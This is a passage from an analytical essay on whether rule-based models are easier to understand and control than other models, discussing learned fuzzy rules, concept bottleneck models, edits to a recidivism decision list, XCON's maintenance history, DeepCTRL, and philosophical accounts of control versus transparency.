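When an expert writes such rules, "high" means what she has in mind. When an algorithm learns them, she only reads the model. Hüllermeier objects that the algorithm places the boundaries of "high" wherever they make the predictions most accurate, and that a few unusual measurements can move them. The result may not match what any reader means by "high". The reader sees either the exact curves, which are technical, or just the word, which may mislead.

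The number of rules adds to the problem. With three labels for each input, a complete grid has 27 rules for three inputs and 59,049 for ten. Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of such models a "myth" and thinks that fuzzy models learned from data are often less interpretable than other kinds, but he offers no experiment to support this. He also says that interpretability is hard to measure objectively, which weakens his comparison as much as the claims he attacks.

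The expert's rules also have negative overlap, even though there are only eight and a person wrote them all. One rule gives a medium yield when the temperature is medium, the time is low and the concentration is high. Another gives a high yield for the same batch, because it applies whenever the temperature is medium and the concentration is high, regardless of time.

*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) presents a more recent method that answers part of the criticism. Before training, the user sets the meanings of "low", "medium" and "high", along with the maximum number of rules and their length. The algorithm then chooses which of these words to use in each rule but can't change their meanings. The experiments on 40 datasets compared accuracy and the number and size of the rules, so they don't show whether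 different readers would agree on where "high" begins. The boundaries of learned age bands are similarly arbitrary, but readers agree on who is 21.

### Rules over concepts that a network has learned

A photograph has no named columns, so researchers who want rules about images must first create the terms. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network scores an image for concepts such as "ear flat" or "eye open", and a second stage uses those scores to make the decision. Some recent systems use rules in the second stage. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) uses rules that require some concepts, exclude others and ignore the rest, and evaluates them by ordinary logic. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), each visual term in a rule gets a probability, and the rule with the highest probability determines the score for its class.

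A person can follow the logic of such rules exactly. But "if the ear is flat" means "if the network gave 'ear flat' a high score", so the condition is only as informative as the network is reliable. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues make this point about rules over concepts in general, and add that the quality of the detection "is hard to assess". Errors also build up as a rule gains conditions. If a network were right about each concept 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all the concepts in a three-condition rule right only 51% of the time.

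*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) shows how misleading the usual check can be. Its concept model detects pain in sheep from their faces, and it identified the state of the ears, eyes and other regions correctly 80.1% of the time. But for every type of region, a single state accounted for between 85.8% and 89.2% of the examples, so always guessing the most common state would have been more accurate than the model.

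The same model's predictions about pain agreed with the correct labels well beyond chance (κ = 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Good final predictions therefore don't prove that the concepts mean what their names suggest, and any rule that uses these concepts would have the same problem. The paper recommends reporting how many true examples of each concept the network finds, compared with how common the concept is.

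*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes another test. Researchers train several models on the same list of concepts and connect the first stage of one to the second stage of another. If "ear flat" means the same thing in both models, the combined model should still work. A large drop in performance suggests that the stages of each original model had adapted to each other, and that the concept scores carry information unrelated to ears. A failed swap is stronger evidence than a successful one, because two networks trained on the same photographs could both have learned to treat a dark background as a flat ear.

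In *AnyBottle* (2026), a network learns the concepts and an automated agent labels them. The experiments didn't require a person to verify the labels, though the paper recommends human review before anyone relies on them for consequential decisions. It also warns that a plausible explanation built from such concepts can create unwarranted trust. If a defendant disputes his number of priors, a clerk can check his file, but a reader can check one of these concepts only by looking at more images to see which ones it responds to. Wentworth thinks we are in this position with every model.

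## Whether rule-based methods are the easiest to control

A model can be easy to change even when it is hard to understand, so rule-based methods might be the easiest to control even if rules explain less than Rudin thinks. If they are, people can change some of a rule-based model's decisions as intended, without affecting the others, more reliably than with any other kind of model.

Rule-based methods can't be the easiest to control in every way. A judge can override a single prediction by disregarding it, which is as easy with a neural network as with a rule list. Any advantage of rules must lie in editing the model or in setting limits on it in advance.

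Builders of expert systems made a narrower claim around 1980, that rules are easy to modify. *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Bottaci's doctoral thesis (Brunel University, 1985), collects about a dozen statements of this claim. John McDermott, whose program R1 configured computers for DEC, called refining and extending such a system "quite easy". Michaelson and Michie thought that because rules were independent of one another, they were much easier to revise than a program in Fortran or Cobol. Some builders disagreed. Aikins warned that changing one rule could affect others in ways that are difficult to predict, and Clancey reported that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify.

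### Four measures of control

None of the statements that Bottaci quotes comes with a measurement. A fair comparison between rules and other methods would need at least four:

- *Success*: of the cases that somebody meant to change, the share that come out as intended.
- *Side effects*: of all other cases, the share whose decisions change too.
- *Effort*: the time, data and expert knowledge that the change takes, including the work of finding out what to change.
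- *Guarantees*: what people can prove about cases that nobody has tried.

Counting an edit's side effects doesn't measure whether people predicted them, and an edit with many predicted side effects may be safer than one with a few unexpected ones. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), which concerns programs that control machines, argues that people should be able to modify a system "with a clear understanding of the consequences". To test this understanding, researchers could ask people to predict which cases an edit will change, then compare the predictions with the results.

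### The case for rules

People can edit a rule without retraining the model. If officials raise an age limit in the arrest list, the change applies to the next defendant. In a neural network, the influence of age is usually spread across many weights, so there is no single number to change. Its owners would typically train it further on new examples and then check what else had changed.

People can also write a limit directly into a decision list. Putting "if the person has no priors, predict no arrest" at the top of the arrest list guarantees that prediction for everyone without priors, including people the rule's author didn't think of. It would change the predictions only for men aged 18 to 20 without priors, since no other rule applies to anyone without priors.

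The third advantage is being able to prove how a model will behave. Formal methods do this for programs, using mathematics and logic to cover every case. A reader can do it for the arrest list without software. The second rule requires at least two priors and the third at least four, so the only people with fewer than two priors who can get "arrest" are men aged 18 to 20.

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, make this case for public administration. Writing for legal scholars, they argue that when software makes important decisions about citizens, officials must be able to control it and explain what it did. One of their examples is software that leads to fines based on tachographs, the devices that record when lorry drivers drive and rest. They argue that substantial control requires formal methods, that these are available only for rule-based AI, and that control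 and transparency seem impossible for neural networks, at least for now. They use "rule-based AI" to mean roughly traditional programming, in which the code follows the logical structure of the task, so their argument covers far more than lists of if-then rules.

Joosten and Montoya García take much of this back in a footnote, where they admit that theoretical results hardly support the claim that neural networks allow less control. Some theorems show that important questions about neural networks are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case. But ordinary programs have the same problem, since no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. They conclude that there is currently no theoretical framework for judging whether rule-based AI allows more control. Their remaining argument is the practical one that many formal methods exist for ordinary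 programs but only "some tentative starts" for neural networks.

Undecidability has little bearing on the models that matter here, because they always stop. A decision list stops when it reaches its default, if not before, and a network that passes its inputs once through a fixed number of layers stops after the last layer. For both, the problem is how long a proof takes.

### What a proof about rain does not cover

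Joosten and Montoya García also limit what formal methods can promise. They imagine a law under which anyone who drives in an industrial area while it is raining may go no faster than 35 kilometres an hour. In logical notation, this becomes

(P and Q) → R,

where P means "you drive in an industrial area", Q means "it rains" and R means "your speed is at most 35 km/h". Logic then guarantees, for example, that nobody can break this law when Q is false. A satellite position can settle P and a speed sensor can settle R. But Q takes judgement, because it is unclear whether very fine droplets drifting slowly down count as rain. The proof holds whatever value somebody enters for Q, so it can't show that a driver who got a fine in heavy mist deserved it.

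Even simple words cause this trouble. A programmer might define "driving" as having a speed above zero, but a driver waiting at a red light is still driving. Defining it as having the engine running also fails, because a driver may be asleep in the cab with the air conditioning on. The arrest list has the same weakness, since a proof about people with more than three priors doesn't establish whether a clerk should have counted a dropped charge.

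Joosten and Montoya García add that people make mistakes in proofs. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical reasoning, can reduce this risk, but they are expensive to use and may contain errors. A proof about a program may also not hold when the program runs on actual processors and other software.

They also think that software should never have discretionary powers, which the law gives to officials so that they can consider each case individually. Officials often follow patterns when they use these powers, and a programmer could write those patterns down as rules. Lawyers would call this fettering, which is when an authority commits itself in advance on matters it is supposed to judge case by case. The rules would give the programmer more control over the outcome and the responsible official less.

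### Edits to the arrest list

We can easily use the Broward County list to test the claim that rules are independent of one another. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20 (rule 1), people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors (rule 2) and anyone with more than three priors (rule 3). It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The table shows the effects of five edits to the original list.

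| Edit | People whose prediction changes to "no arrest" |
|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | Men aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer priors |
| Reverse the outcome of rule 1 | All men aged 18 to 20 |
| Reverse the outcome of rule 1 and move it below rule 3 | Men aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer priors |
| Delete rule 3 | Everyone with more than three priors, except men aged 18 to 20 |
| Change "two or three" in rule 2 to "two or more", then delete rule 3 | Everyone with more than three priors, except men aged 18 to 20 and anyone aged 21 to 23 |

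After rule 1 is deleted, rule 3 still predicts arrest for men under 21 who have more than three priors. The deletion is therefore enough if officials wanted the list to stop predicting arrest from age and sex alone, but not if they wanted it never to predict arrest for men under 21.

Reversing the outcome of rule 1 clears those men, but it creates a new inequality. A 19-year-old man with five priors now gets "no arrest", while a 19-year-old woman with the same record still gets "arrest" from rule 3. The edit also creates a negative overlap between rules 1 and 3, so five priors no longer guarantee a prediction of arrest.

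Deleting rule 3 has a stranger effect. A man of 22 with two priors still gets "arrest" from rule 2, but a man of 22 with ten priors gets "no arrest". The upper limit in rule 2 made no difference while rule 3 was there, so rule 2 could equally have said "two or more". With that wording, the man with ten priors would still get "arrest" after the deletion. Two lists that agree on every case can therefore respond differently to the same edit, so testing a model's decisions won't show how easy it is to change safely.

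Decision lists do offer one firm assurance, which is that an edit can't affect any case that an earlier rule decides. Adding a rule at the bottom is therefore fairly safe, while adding one at the top can affect anyone. With three rules, a person can work out every consequence on paper, as in the table. For a long list, a SAT solver of the kind that Siala and colleagues used to find overlapping rules could look for a case x such that

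x is outside the group that the edit should affect, and old list(x) ≠ new list(x).

If the solver proves that no such case exists, the edit has no side effects. The check can be hard in the worst case, but solvers have handled a related task on lists of up to 2,055 rules. The ability to check edits this way is a stronger argument for rules than their supposed independence, because it holds even when the rules depend on each other.

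The proof that CORELS gives for its list also stops applying once somebody edits the list by hand. Officials could instead run the search again with a new restriction, but the new search might change the rules for people they never meant to affect.

### Whether the rules or their organisation make changes easy

Bottaci distinguishes two meanings of "easy to modify". The first is that rules are a convenient language for recording what experts know, just as a high-level programming language is more convenient than machine code. The second, more ambitious meaning is that a rule base is extensible. Bottaci calls a change an extension if the programmer can put the new fact straight into the system without asking the expert for anything else.

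To test this, Bottaci wrote a small program, NAVIGATE-1, that gives routes between towns. Each rule contains a whole route, such as from A to D through B and C. Adding a route is an extension, because the programmer just writes another rule.

When a new road opens between two towns, a human navigator adjusts at once, but the programmer can't tell which rules to change, because the road may shorten the journey from X to Y even if the old route passed through neither town. The programmer has to ask the expert again about the affected routes, so this change isn't an extension.

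Bottaci's second version, NAVIGATE-2, has a rule for each town that lists the roads leading out of it, and rules that give the direction from one town to another. At each town, the program takes the road whose direction is closest to that of the destination. The programmer can now add a road without considering any routes.

NAVIGATE-1 and NAVIGATE-2 both use rules, but only NAVIGATE-2 can be extended to include a new road. NAVIGATE-3 can be extended too, and it stores the same facts as NAVIGATE-2 in frames rather than rules. Frames are structured descriptions with a slot for each property. Bottaci concludes that rules are no more or less extensible than other representations, and that extensibility depends on how the designer has organised the knowledge.

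Bottaci built these toy programs to make a point, but the thesis also compares real systems, including CENTAUR, which combined rules with frames to interpret lung function tests. Some of its rules suggested a diagnosis as soon as a particular finding appeared. Bottaci considers an expert who wants non-specific findings, which fit many diseases, to count only when a diagnosis is already under consideration. The programmer could add a condition to each rule about a non-specific finding, requiring the diagnosis to have a certainty above 200.

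The new condition introduces an error. If the program tries one of these rules before a specific finding has raised the certainty, the rule fails and the program ignores that evidence. The programmer can fix this by putting all the rules about specific findings first, but the next person to edit the rules couldn't tell from them why they are in that order. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's rebuilt version of MYCIN, already distinguished the two kinds of finding and kept its strategy separate from its medical facts. In NEOMYCIN, the programmer could make the whole change by adding two meta-rules.

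People have to understand how a designer organised the knowledge before they can change it. An obscure notation makes that harder, and Bottaci does not say that notation is irrelevant. The thesis also provides little evidence about effort, since Bottaci analysed the changes rather than timing people as they made them. But NAVIGATE-1 is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim that if-then form guarantees easy changes.

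### Seven years of changes to XCON

People at DEC constantly had to edit the rules in McDermott's program R1, which DEC called XCON. The program checked orders for VAX computers, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Customers could choose from many components, some of which didn't work together. Many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed.

In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes XCON's first years from inside DEC. Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. DEC formed a group to maintain it, but most of the members were not experts in AI, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules. It had 2,500 when Polit's article appeared in the winter of 1984–85. Polit thought maintenance was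 probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The rules also form about 19.2 million pairs, and although most pairs probably never interact, anyone changing a rule has to know which ones do. Soloway and colleagues say that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor explain in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large systems often don't specify what each rule is for, which makes the rules difficult to understand and modify.

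New products and options caused the amount of work, and any program that configured them would have had to keep up, whether or not it used rules. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe PROSE, a similar program at AT&T that configured telephone equipment and stored most of its knowledge in frames. They call maintenance the most serious drawback of DEC's program and put its yearly rate of change at 40 to 50%, but some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast.

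Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE, believe it was easier to maintain, but they give no hours or error counts to compare with DEC's. PROSE's software often caught contradictions in the knowledge base before anyone ran the program, and product experts could read the descriptions with a little help. PROSE also needed some rules. For example, two kinds of circuit board shared seven slots on a shelf, so a rule limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other.

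DEC responded by developing a new language, RIME, and starting to rewrite XCON in it. RIME was also rule-based, so DEC evidently didn't think rules were the problem. That fits Bottaci's view that organisation matters more than if-then form. XCON also deserves some credit as an example of control, since DEC made thousands of changes a year while the program stayed in daily use. But McDermott's remark that such a system is quite easy to extend didn't hold for XCON, at least once it had thousands of rules and its original author was no longer in charge.

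### A dial inside a neural network

Rules can also control models that are not rule-based. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, present a method called DeepCTRL, which lets a user set the strength of a rule inside a neural network while the network is in use. One part of the network learns from the data and another part learns from the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 determines how much each contributes to the output. Training reduces the average value of

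α × (penalty for breaking the rule) + ρ × (1 − α) × (prediction error)

over many random values of α, most of them close to 0 or 1. The constant ρ puts the two terms on the same scale. Because the network has practised with many values of α, the user can choose one later without retraining.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The network had to predict the pendulum's next position and speed. Since the pendulum loses energy through friction, the rule was that its energy must never rise. The researchers looked for settings at which more than 90% of the predictions on a validation set obeyed the rule. An α above 0.6 was enough, but on test data only 80.2% did. The usual method, which fixes the weight of the rule before training, reached 71.6% on the test data when tuned for the same target.

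DeepCTRL did better than the older method, but about one in five of its predictions still broke a law of physics. Seo and colleagues write that the setting "guarantees" 80.2%, but they measured this rate on one test set, and it might be lower on another. By contrast, a rule at the top of a decision list applies to every case that meets its conditions. Raising α also influences every prediction, and at high settings the predictions of the pendulum's position and speed became less accurate. The user can adjust only the rule used in training, and a different rule would require retraining the network.

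Unlike an ordinary decision list, DeepCTRL lets users adjust how strongly a rule affects predictions by changing a value called α. This helps because many useful rules hold only most of the time, such as the rule that a shop sells less of a product when its price goes up. When Seo and colleagues predicted sales, the best value of α was higher for products whose sales followed this rule more closely.

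They also trained a network to predict heart disease on patients who often didn't fit the rule that higher blood pressure means higher risk. On a group in which most people did fit the rule, increasing α reduced the error without retraining. A rule in a decision list either applies or doesn't, so the only way to weaken it is to rewrite its conditions.

There is a simpler way to enforce strict limits. A hospital could use any model to suggest a dose and then add one line of code that lowers any dose above the maximum to the maximum. This works every time, even if nobody can read the model, though it does not improve the doses below the maximum. The added line is itself a rule, which shows that rules are a good way to control a model, but not that models made entirely of rules are the easiest to control.

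### Editing a model that adds up points

Rule lists also have a rival among readable models. In an additive model, people can edit one feature's contribution and leave the others alone. Rudin's scoring system for arrest within three years of release has five items, one of which adds a point for being aged 18 to 24. The risks that she prints fit the formula

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score)).

If officials remove the item for ages 18 to 24, everyone in that age group loses exactly one point and nobody else's score changes. No other item can restore the point. By contrast, rule 3 still flags a 19-year-old man with five priors after rule 1 is removed. But the effect on estimated risk depends on the person's original score. The risk falls from 73.1% to 50% for someone who had two points, but only from 95.3% to 88.1% for someone who had four.

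Other edits are easier with rules. If officials wanted to drop the point only for young people without prior arrests, they would have to add an item for that combination to the points-based model, which otherwise treats age and record separately. In a rule list, they could write the combination as a single rule. A generalised additive model has the same strength and weakness as the points-based model. People can redraw the curve for age without changing anything else, but the new curve applies to everyone of a given age.

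Correlated features can undermine edits to either kind of model. A doctor who sees that a pneumonia model treats asthma as lowering the risk can set asthma's contribution to zero. But if the model also uses a record of asthma medication, that feature may carry part of the same pattern, and patients with asthma could still get risk estimates that are too low. Deleting a rule about asthma from a rule list would leave the same problem.

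### Proofs about neural networks

Formal proofs are possible for neural networks too. Take a small network with three hidden units, whose inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that it computes

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x − y)
h₃ = max(0, y − x)
output = 0.1 + 0.5h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.1h₃.

None of the hidden units can exceed 1, so the output can never exceed 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, and a reader can follow it without knowing what h₁ stands for. The limit is loose because h₂ and h₃ can't both be positive. The highest possible output is 0.6, when x and y are both 1.

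Verification software automates this kind of reasoning and can handle much larger networks. As of 2026, it mostly proves narrow, numerical properties, for example that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular picture can alter the label a network gives it. Larger networks are harder to verify because each hidden unit can be either zero or positive. Three units allow at most 8 combinations, but 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a solver has to rule out most combinations without checking each one.

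Long decision lists present a similar difficulty, because proving that a list never gives a certain outcome can require solving the satisfiability problem. Much of the advantage that Joosten and Montoya García see in rule-based AI therefore comes from small size. People can prove properties of a three-rule list or a three-unit network by hand, but they need software for larger ones.

Proving that a chatbot with billions of parameters never gives harmful advice would be hard partly because of the model's size. The proof would also require a formal definition of "harmful advice", which is much harder to write than one of "raining".

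## Whether control is part of transparency or a separate property

Some researchers count control as part of transparency. They have in mind people like an official who edits the arrest list and correctly foresees every consequence, and who therefore seems to have understood it. Others treat control as a separate property, and point to people who can control a model without understanding it or understand it without being able to control it. A hospital can cap the doses that a model suggests even if nobody can read the model, so at least one kind of control requires no understanding.

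### Knowing what would change

The main philosophical argument for counting control as part of transparency comes from theories of causation. On a manipulability theory, causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and manipulability*, 2008). James Woodward's version, interventionism, holds roughly that one thing causes another if a suitable intervention on the first would change the second. Woodward applies the same idea to explanation. He holds that a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different.

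The arrest list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no priors. It would predict "no arrest" if he were 21, if he were a woman, or if rule 1 were deleted, but deleting rule 3 would make no difference. Someone who can give answers like these for any defendant and any edit understands nearly all of the procedure. Reliably predicting the effects of edits is therefore evidence of understanding.

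The argument doesn't require anyone to be able to make the edits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts older manipulability theories, which gave human action a central role, with more recent work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. Astronomers can know how the tides would change if the Moon were further away, although nobody can move it. Interventionism connects understanding with knowing what a change would do. Controllability also requires the power to make the change, which depends on passwords, job titles and the law as much as on the model.

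Critics say that manipulability theories of causation are circular, because intervening on something already means causing it to change. This objection matters less for rule lists, since anyone who edits one knows what changing a line involves and only needs to find out what effect the change has.

Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, acknowledges the argument for a more important rival view, that underlying laws and mechanisms explain what a causal claim means better than facts about interventions do. For rule lists, the two views nearly agree if interventions include changes to the rules as well as to the facts of a case. The arrest list gives the same predictions whether its second rule requires "two or three" priors or "two or more", until somebody deletes rule 3. A person who knows only how predictions vary with the facts therefore doesn't know the list's steps.

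### Definitions that require intervention

Some researchers include intervention in the definition of interpretability. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) says that a model has "generative interpretability" if it passes through intermediate states that people can understand without outside tools, and if changing a state changes whatever depends on it. Yang's example is a system for handling refund requests that calculates the refund amount as a separate step, so the company can check and correct the amount before paying it.

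Yang requires the states to be meaningful because people can't spot a wrong value unless it is in terms they understand. The other condition excludes readable states that play no part in the decision. If a screen showed "refund: $20" while the system calculated the payment separately, correcting the figure on the screen wouldn't change the payment.

Yang classes rule-based systems separately, as interpretable before they receive any input, because their readable rules already determine the output for every input. The arrest list still meets both of Yang's conditions. Its intermediate states are whether each rule applies, and a clerk could in principle set "rule 1 applies" to false for one defendant and let the list continue. A 19-year-old man with no priors would then get "no arrest", while one with five priors would still get "arrest", from rule 3. This is more precise control than overriding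 the prediction, because the other rules stay in force.

But the court's software might not let a clerk do this. Yang's definition requires that later steps depend on earlier ones, not that any particular person can change them. It also lists meaning and intervention as two conditions, and a model can meet either without the other. So they are different properties, even though the definition requires both.

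*Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* also aims for people to understand the consequences of the changes they make. One of its programs swings a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. When the pendulum is within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of upright, the program calculates the push from the angle and the speed. Otherwise, it pushes with full force in the direction the pendulum is already moving.

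Anyone who reads the program can tell that raising 0.5 to 1 would make the balancing formula apply to more positions. But the program doesn't include the physics that determines whether the pendulum would still reach the top, so an engineer would have to calculate or simulate the result. Similarly, officials who edit the arrest list can work out exactly whose predictions will change, but not how judges will respond or how many of those people will reoffend.

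*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability" and uses it to check explanations of language models. If a feature inside a model supposedly stands for Paris, increasing it should produce more references to Paris. But the paper also reports that researchers typically design methods for either understanding or control, and seldom for both, which suggests that the two often don't go together in practice.

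### Reasons to keep them apart

Machines and people each have some concepts that the other lacks. In the talk *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism*, Been Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind reportedly distinguished interpretability, which brings a machine's knowledge to people, from controllability, which brings human concepts to the machine.

Kim's written work separates understanding from control less strictly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also describe control as specifying human concepts to machines, but they call understanding and control "often two sides of the same coin". They reason that people usually communicate with a machine to get it to do something, and that better understanding should improve the communication.

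One of their own examples supports the stricter view. Researchers found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond human play, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters learned something from the program but gained no control over it.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) say that they value human understanding in itself, whereas researchers have mostly treated explanations as a means to some other goal, such as debugging or trust. If understanding is worth having even when it changes nothing, control can't be the only measure of it.

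Ayonrinde, in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, uses "interpretability" for communication in both directions between a model and the person interpreting it, though some reserve the word for one direction. Rules may make the two directions especially easy to confuse. An expert who writes "if the person has no priors, predict no arrest" gives the machine a human idea, but if an algorithm learns the same rule from data, a reader gets an idea from the machine. Because people write and read rules in the same language, they can mistake the ease of writing a rule for evidence that they understand the rules already in the model.

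*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) separates insights from actions. An insight is a finding about how a model works, and an action is a decision that somebody would not have made without an insight. The paper places actions outside interpretability itself, but argues that researchers should judge their work partly by the actions it makes possible, and that they do this too rarely. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

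In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman replies that the field needs no new framework for actionability. In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves a person's choices, so information has no value to someone with only one option. This may be a good measure of an explanation's usefulness, but it would be a bad measure of understanding. A defendant who learns the three rules of the arrest list may have no decision to make, but he can understand them as well as the judge can.

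Orgad and colleagues still use interventions to test insights. They consider an explanation faithful if changing the parts it names has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. On this view, control is evidence of understanding but not part of it, just as a patient's recovery can be evidence for a diagnosis.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reach a similar position by a more formal route. In *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), they argue that being able to predict a model's outputs is essential to interpretability but not enough for it. They add three requirements:

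- The model keeps only the information that the task needs.
- Its variables mean the same to the model as they do to the person.
- Its form is one that the person can reason with.

To illustrate the last requirement, they imagine a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who can only add up separate factors can't reproduce its answers, but a researcher who can also consider combinations of factors can.

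Barbiero and colleagues treat interventions as one of the things people can do with a model once it is interpretable, not as a requirement for interpretability. On this account, interpretability leads to control, but a model could also be controllable for other reasons.

### Four cases

If control and understanding are separate, it should be possible to find people with both, with neither, and with each one alone.

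| | Can change the decisions | Cannot change them |
|---|---|---|
| Can follow the steps | An official who works out an edit to the arrest list by hand | An applicant who knows a bank's fixed scoring rule |
| Cannot follow the steps | A user who discovers that an odd word shortens a chatbot's answers | A defendant with a COMPAS score |

Suppose the bank gives one point for having a job, one for two years at the same address and one for never having missed a payment, and lends to anyone with at least two points. The applicant has a job, but she moved last year and once missed a payment, so the bank refuses her. She can work out her own result, anyone else's, and what would happen if the bank changed the rule, but she has no power to change it.

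She does have some control over the facts about herself, since she would qualify if she stayed at her address for another year. Researchers call this recourse. Orgad and colleagues describe work in which an explanation counts as actionable if it helps people see how to get a different outcome, for example by increasing their income. Knowing the rule gives her this kind of control but no control over the model. Under some rules, people have no recourse either. They can't change their age or undo prior offences, so a 20-year-old man with a clean record can only wait until he turns 21.

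The applicant knows what each change would do, so her case is consistent with interventionism. It is a counterexample only to the view that understanding a process requires being able to control it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) report a case of control without understanding. They taught a small language model an invented word by training it to give one-sentence answers whenever a prompt used that word. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Adding a request for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions shortened the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply from 37 sentences to 4 in a different model that had never learned the invented word.

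The researchers were surprised, because "lack" has no obvious connection with brevity. An interventionist could say that they now understood what happens when they add the word. But they couldn't tell from this why it worked, or whether "shortage" would work too. If understanding comes in degrees, according to how many such questions a person can answer, the researchers had very little understanding but a fair amount of control.

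A defendant scored by COMPAS has neither transparency nor control, because he can't inspect the tool or change what it does. The judge can disregard the score, so she has control over the decision even if she understands the tool no better than he does.

These cases show that a person can have either actual control or understanding without the other. But understanding can still contribute to control, as it does for the official with the arrest list. To tell her apart from the chatbot user, an observer would have to know how each of them found the change that worked.

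### Control found by trial and control predicted in advance

Successful control is strong evidence of understanding only if a person without understanding would probably have failed. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

(chance of success for someone who follows the steps) ÷ (chance of success for someone who doesn't).

A ratio of 1 means that success is no evidence at all.

Suppose an official wants a secret scoring tool to flag fewer young people without changing the results for anyone over 25. She doesn't know how the tool works, but she can try different settings and check the results. If each setting has an independent 10% chance of doing what she wants, she has about a 96% chance of finding one that works in 30 tries, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. Someone who understood the tool would be almost certain to succeed. Success is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.96) with understanding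 as without it, so it is almost no evidence that a person understands the tool.

Now suppose she has to predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. For each of ten defendants, the testers toss a coin to decide whether to pick someone whose result will change or someone whose result won't. A person who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If a person who follows the steps would get all ten right 90% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 920. The percentages are invented, but this ratio would still differ from the earlier one if the percentages were very different.

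The testers have to choose the defendants carefully. If officials replace "18 to 20" in rule 1 with "18 to 19", the prediction changes only for 20-year-old men with three or fewer priors. A random group of ten defendants might include no such man, and then somebody who always answered "no change" would get full marks. The edit should also be new to the person being tested, who could otherwise answer from memory.

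For most models, no test can cover every case. Barbiero and colleagues note that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The arrest list is much easier to test because it divides adults into only three age bands, three ranges of priors and two sexes, which makes 18 combinations. Someone who claims to know what deleting or moving a rule would do can state the result for each one.

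A failed prediction is also evidence of how well someone understands a rule list. An official who expects deleting rule 1 to clear every man under 21 has overlooked rule 3, so she has misunderstood the list, even if she has edited it successfully before.

Correct predictions still don't prove that a process is transparent, since a person can make them without having followed its steps. The official could use a SAT solver to find exactly which of a model's predictions an edit will change. With a secret tool, she could use a vendor's manual that accurately lists the effect of every setting. In both cases she could reliably control the process and predict the effects of her changes without ever having inspected it. Her predictions would be evidence of transparency only if she made them herself from the rules, without such help.

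The same person can also use both methods. To find the pendulum program, researchers had a language model write around 10,000 candidates in each run, tested them in a simulation and kept the best. Once they had a program that swings the pendulum upright, they read its code to work out how it does so. The success of the search is not evidence that the program is readable, because the search would have worked equally well if the code had been unreadable.

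### Measuring the two in people

In apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how well the same people could predict a model's output, which is close to understanding it, and override its mistakes, which is close to controlling it. Seeing a model's internals helped people predict its output, at least when it had few features, but made them worse at overriding its large mistakes. That would be surprising if both abilities depended on a single property. The participants couldn't edit the model, however, so the result doesn't show whether they would have edited it well.

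Orgad and colleagues likewise recommend separate tests of whether people understand an explanation and whether it helps them with their task. They cite evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

An experiment on rule lists could go further by letting some participants read the rules, some adjust how strict the list is, some do both and some do neither. Those who could adjust the strictness would try to reach a target, such as flagging 10% fewer people. Everyone would then predict the effect of an edit that nobody had tried. If participants who could only adjust the strictness reached the target as often as those who could also read the rules, but made worse predictions, their success would reflect trial and error.

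### Separate rights in European law

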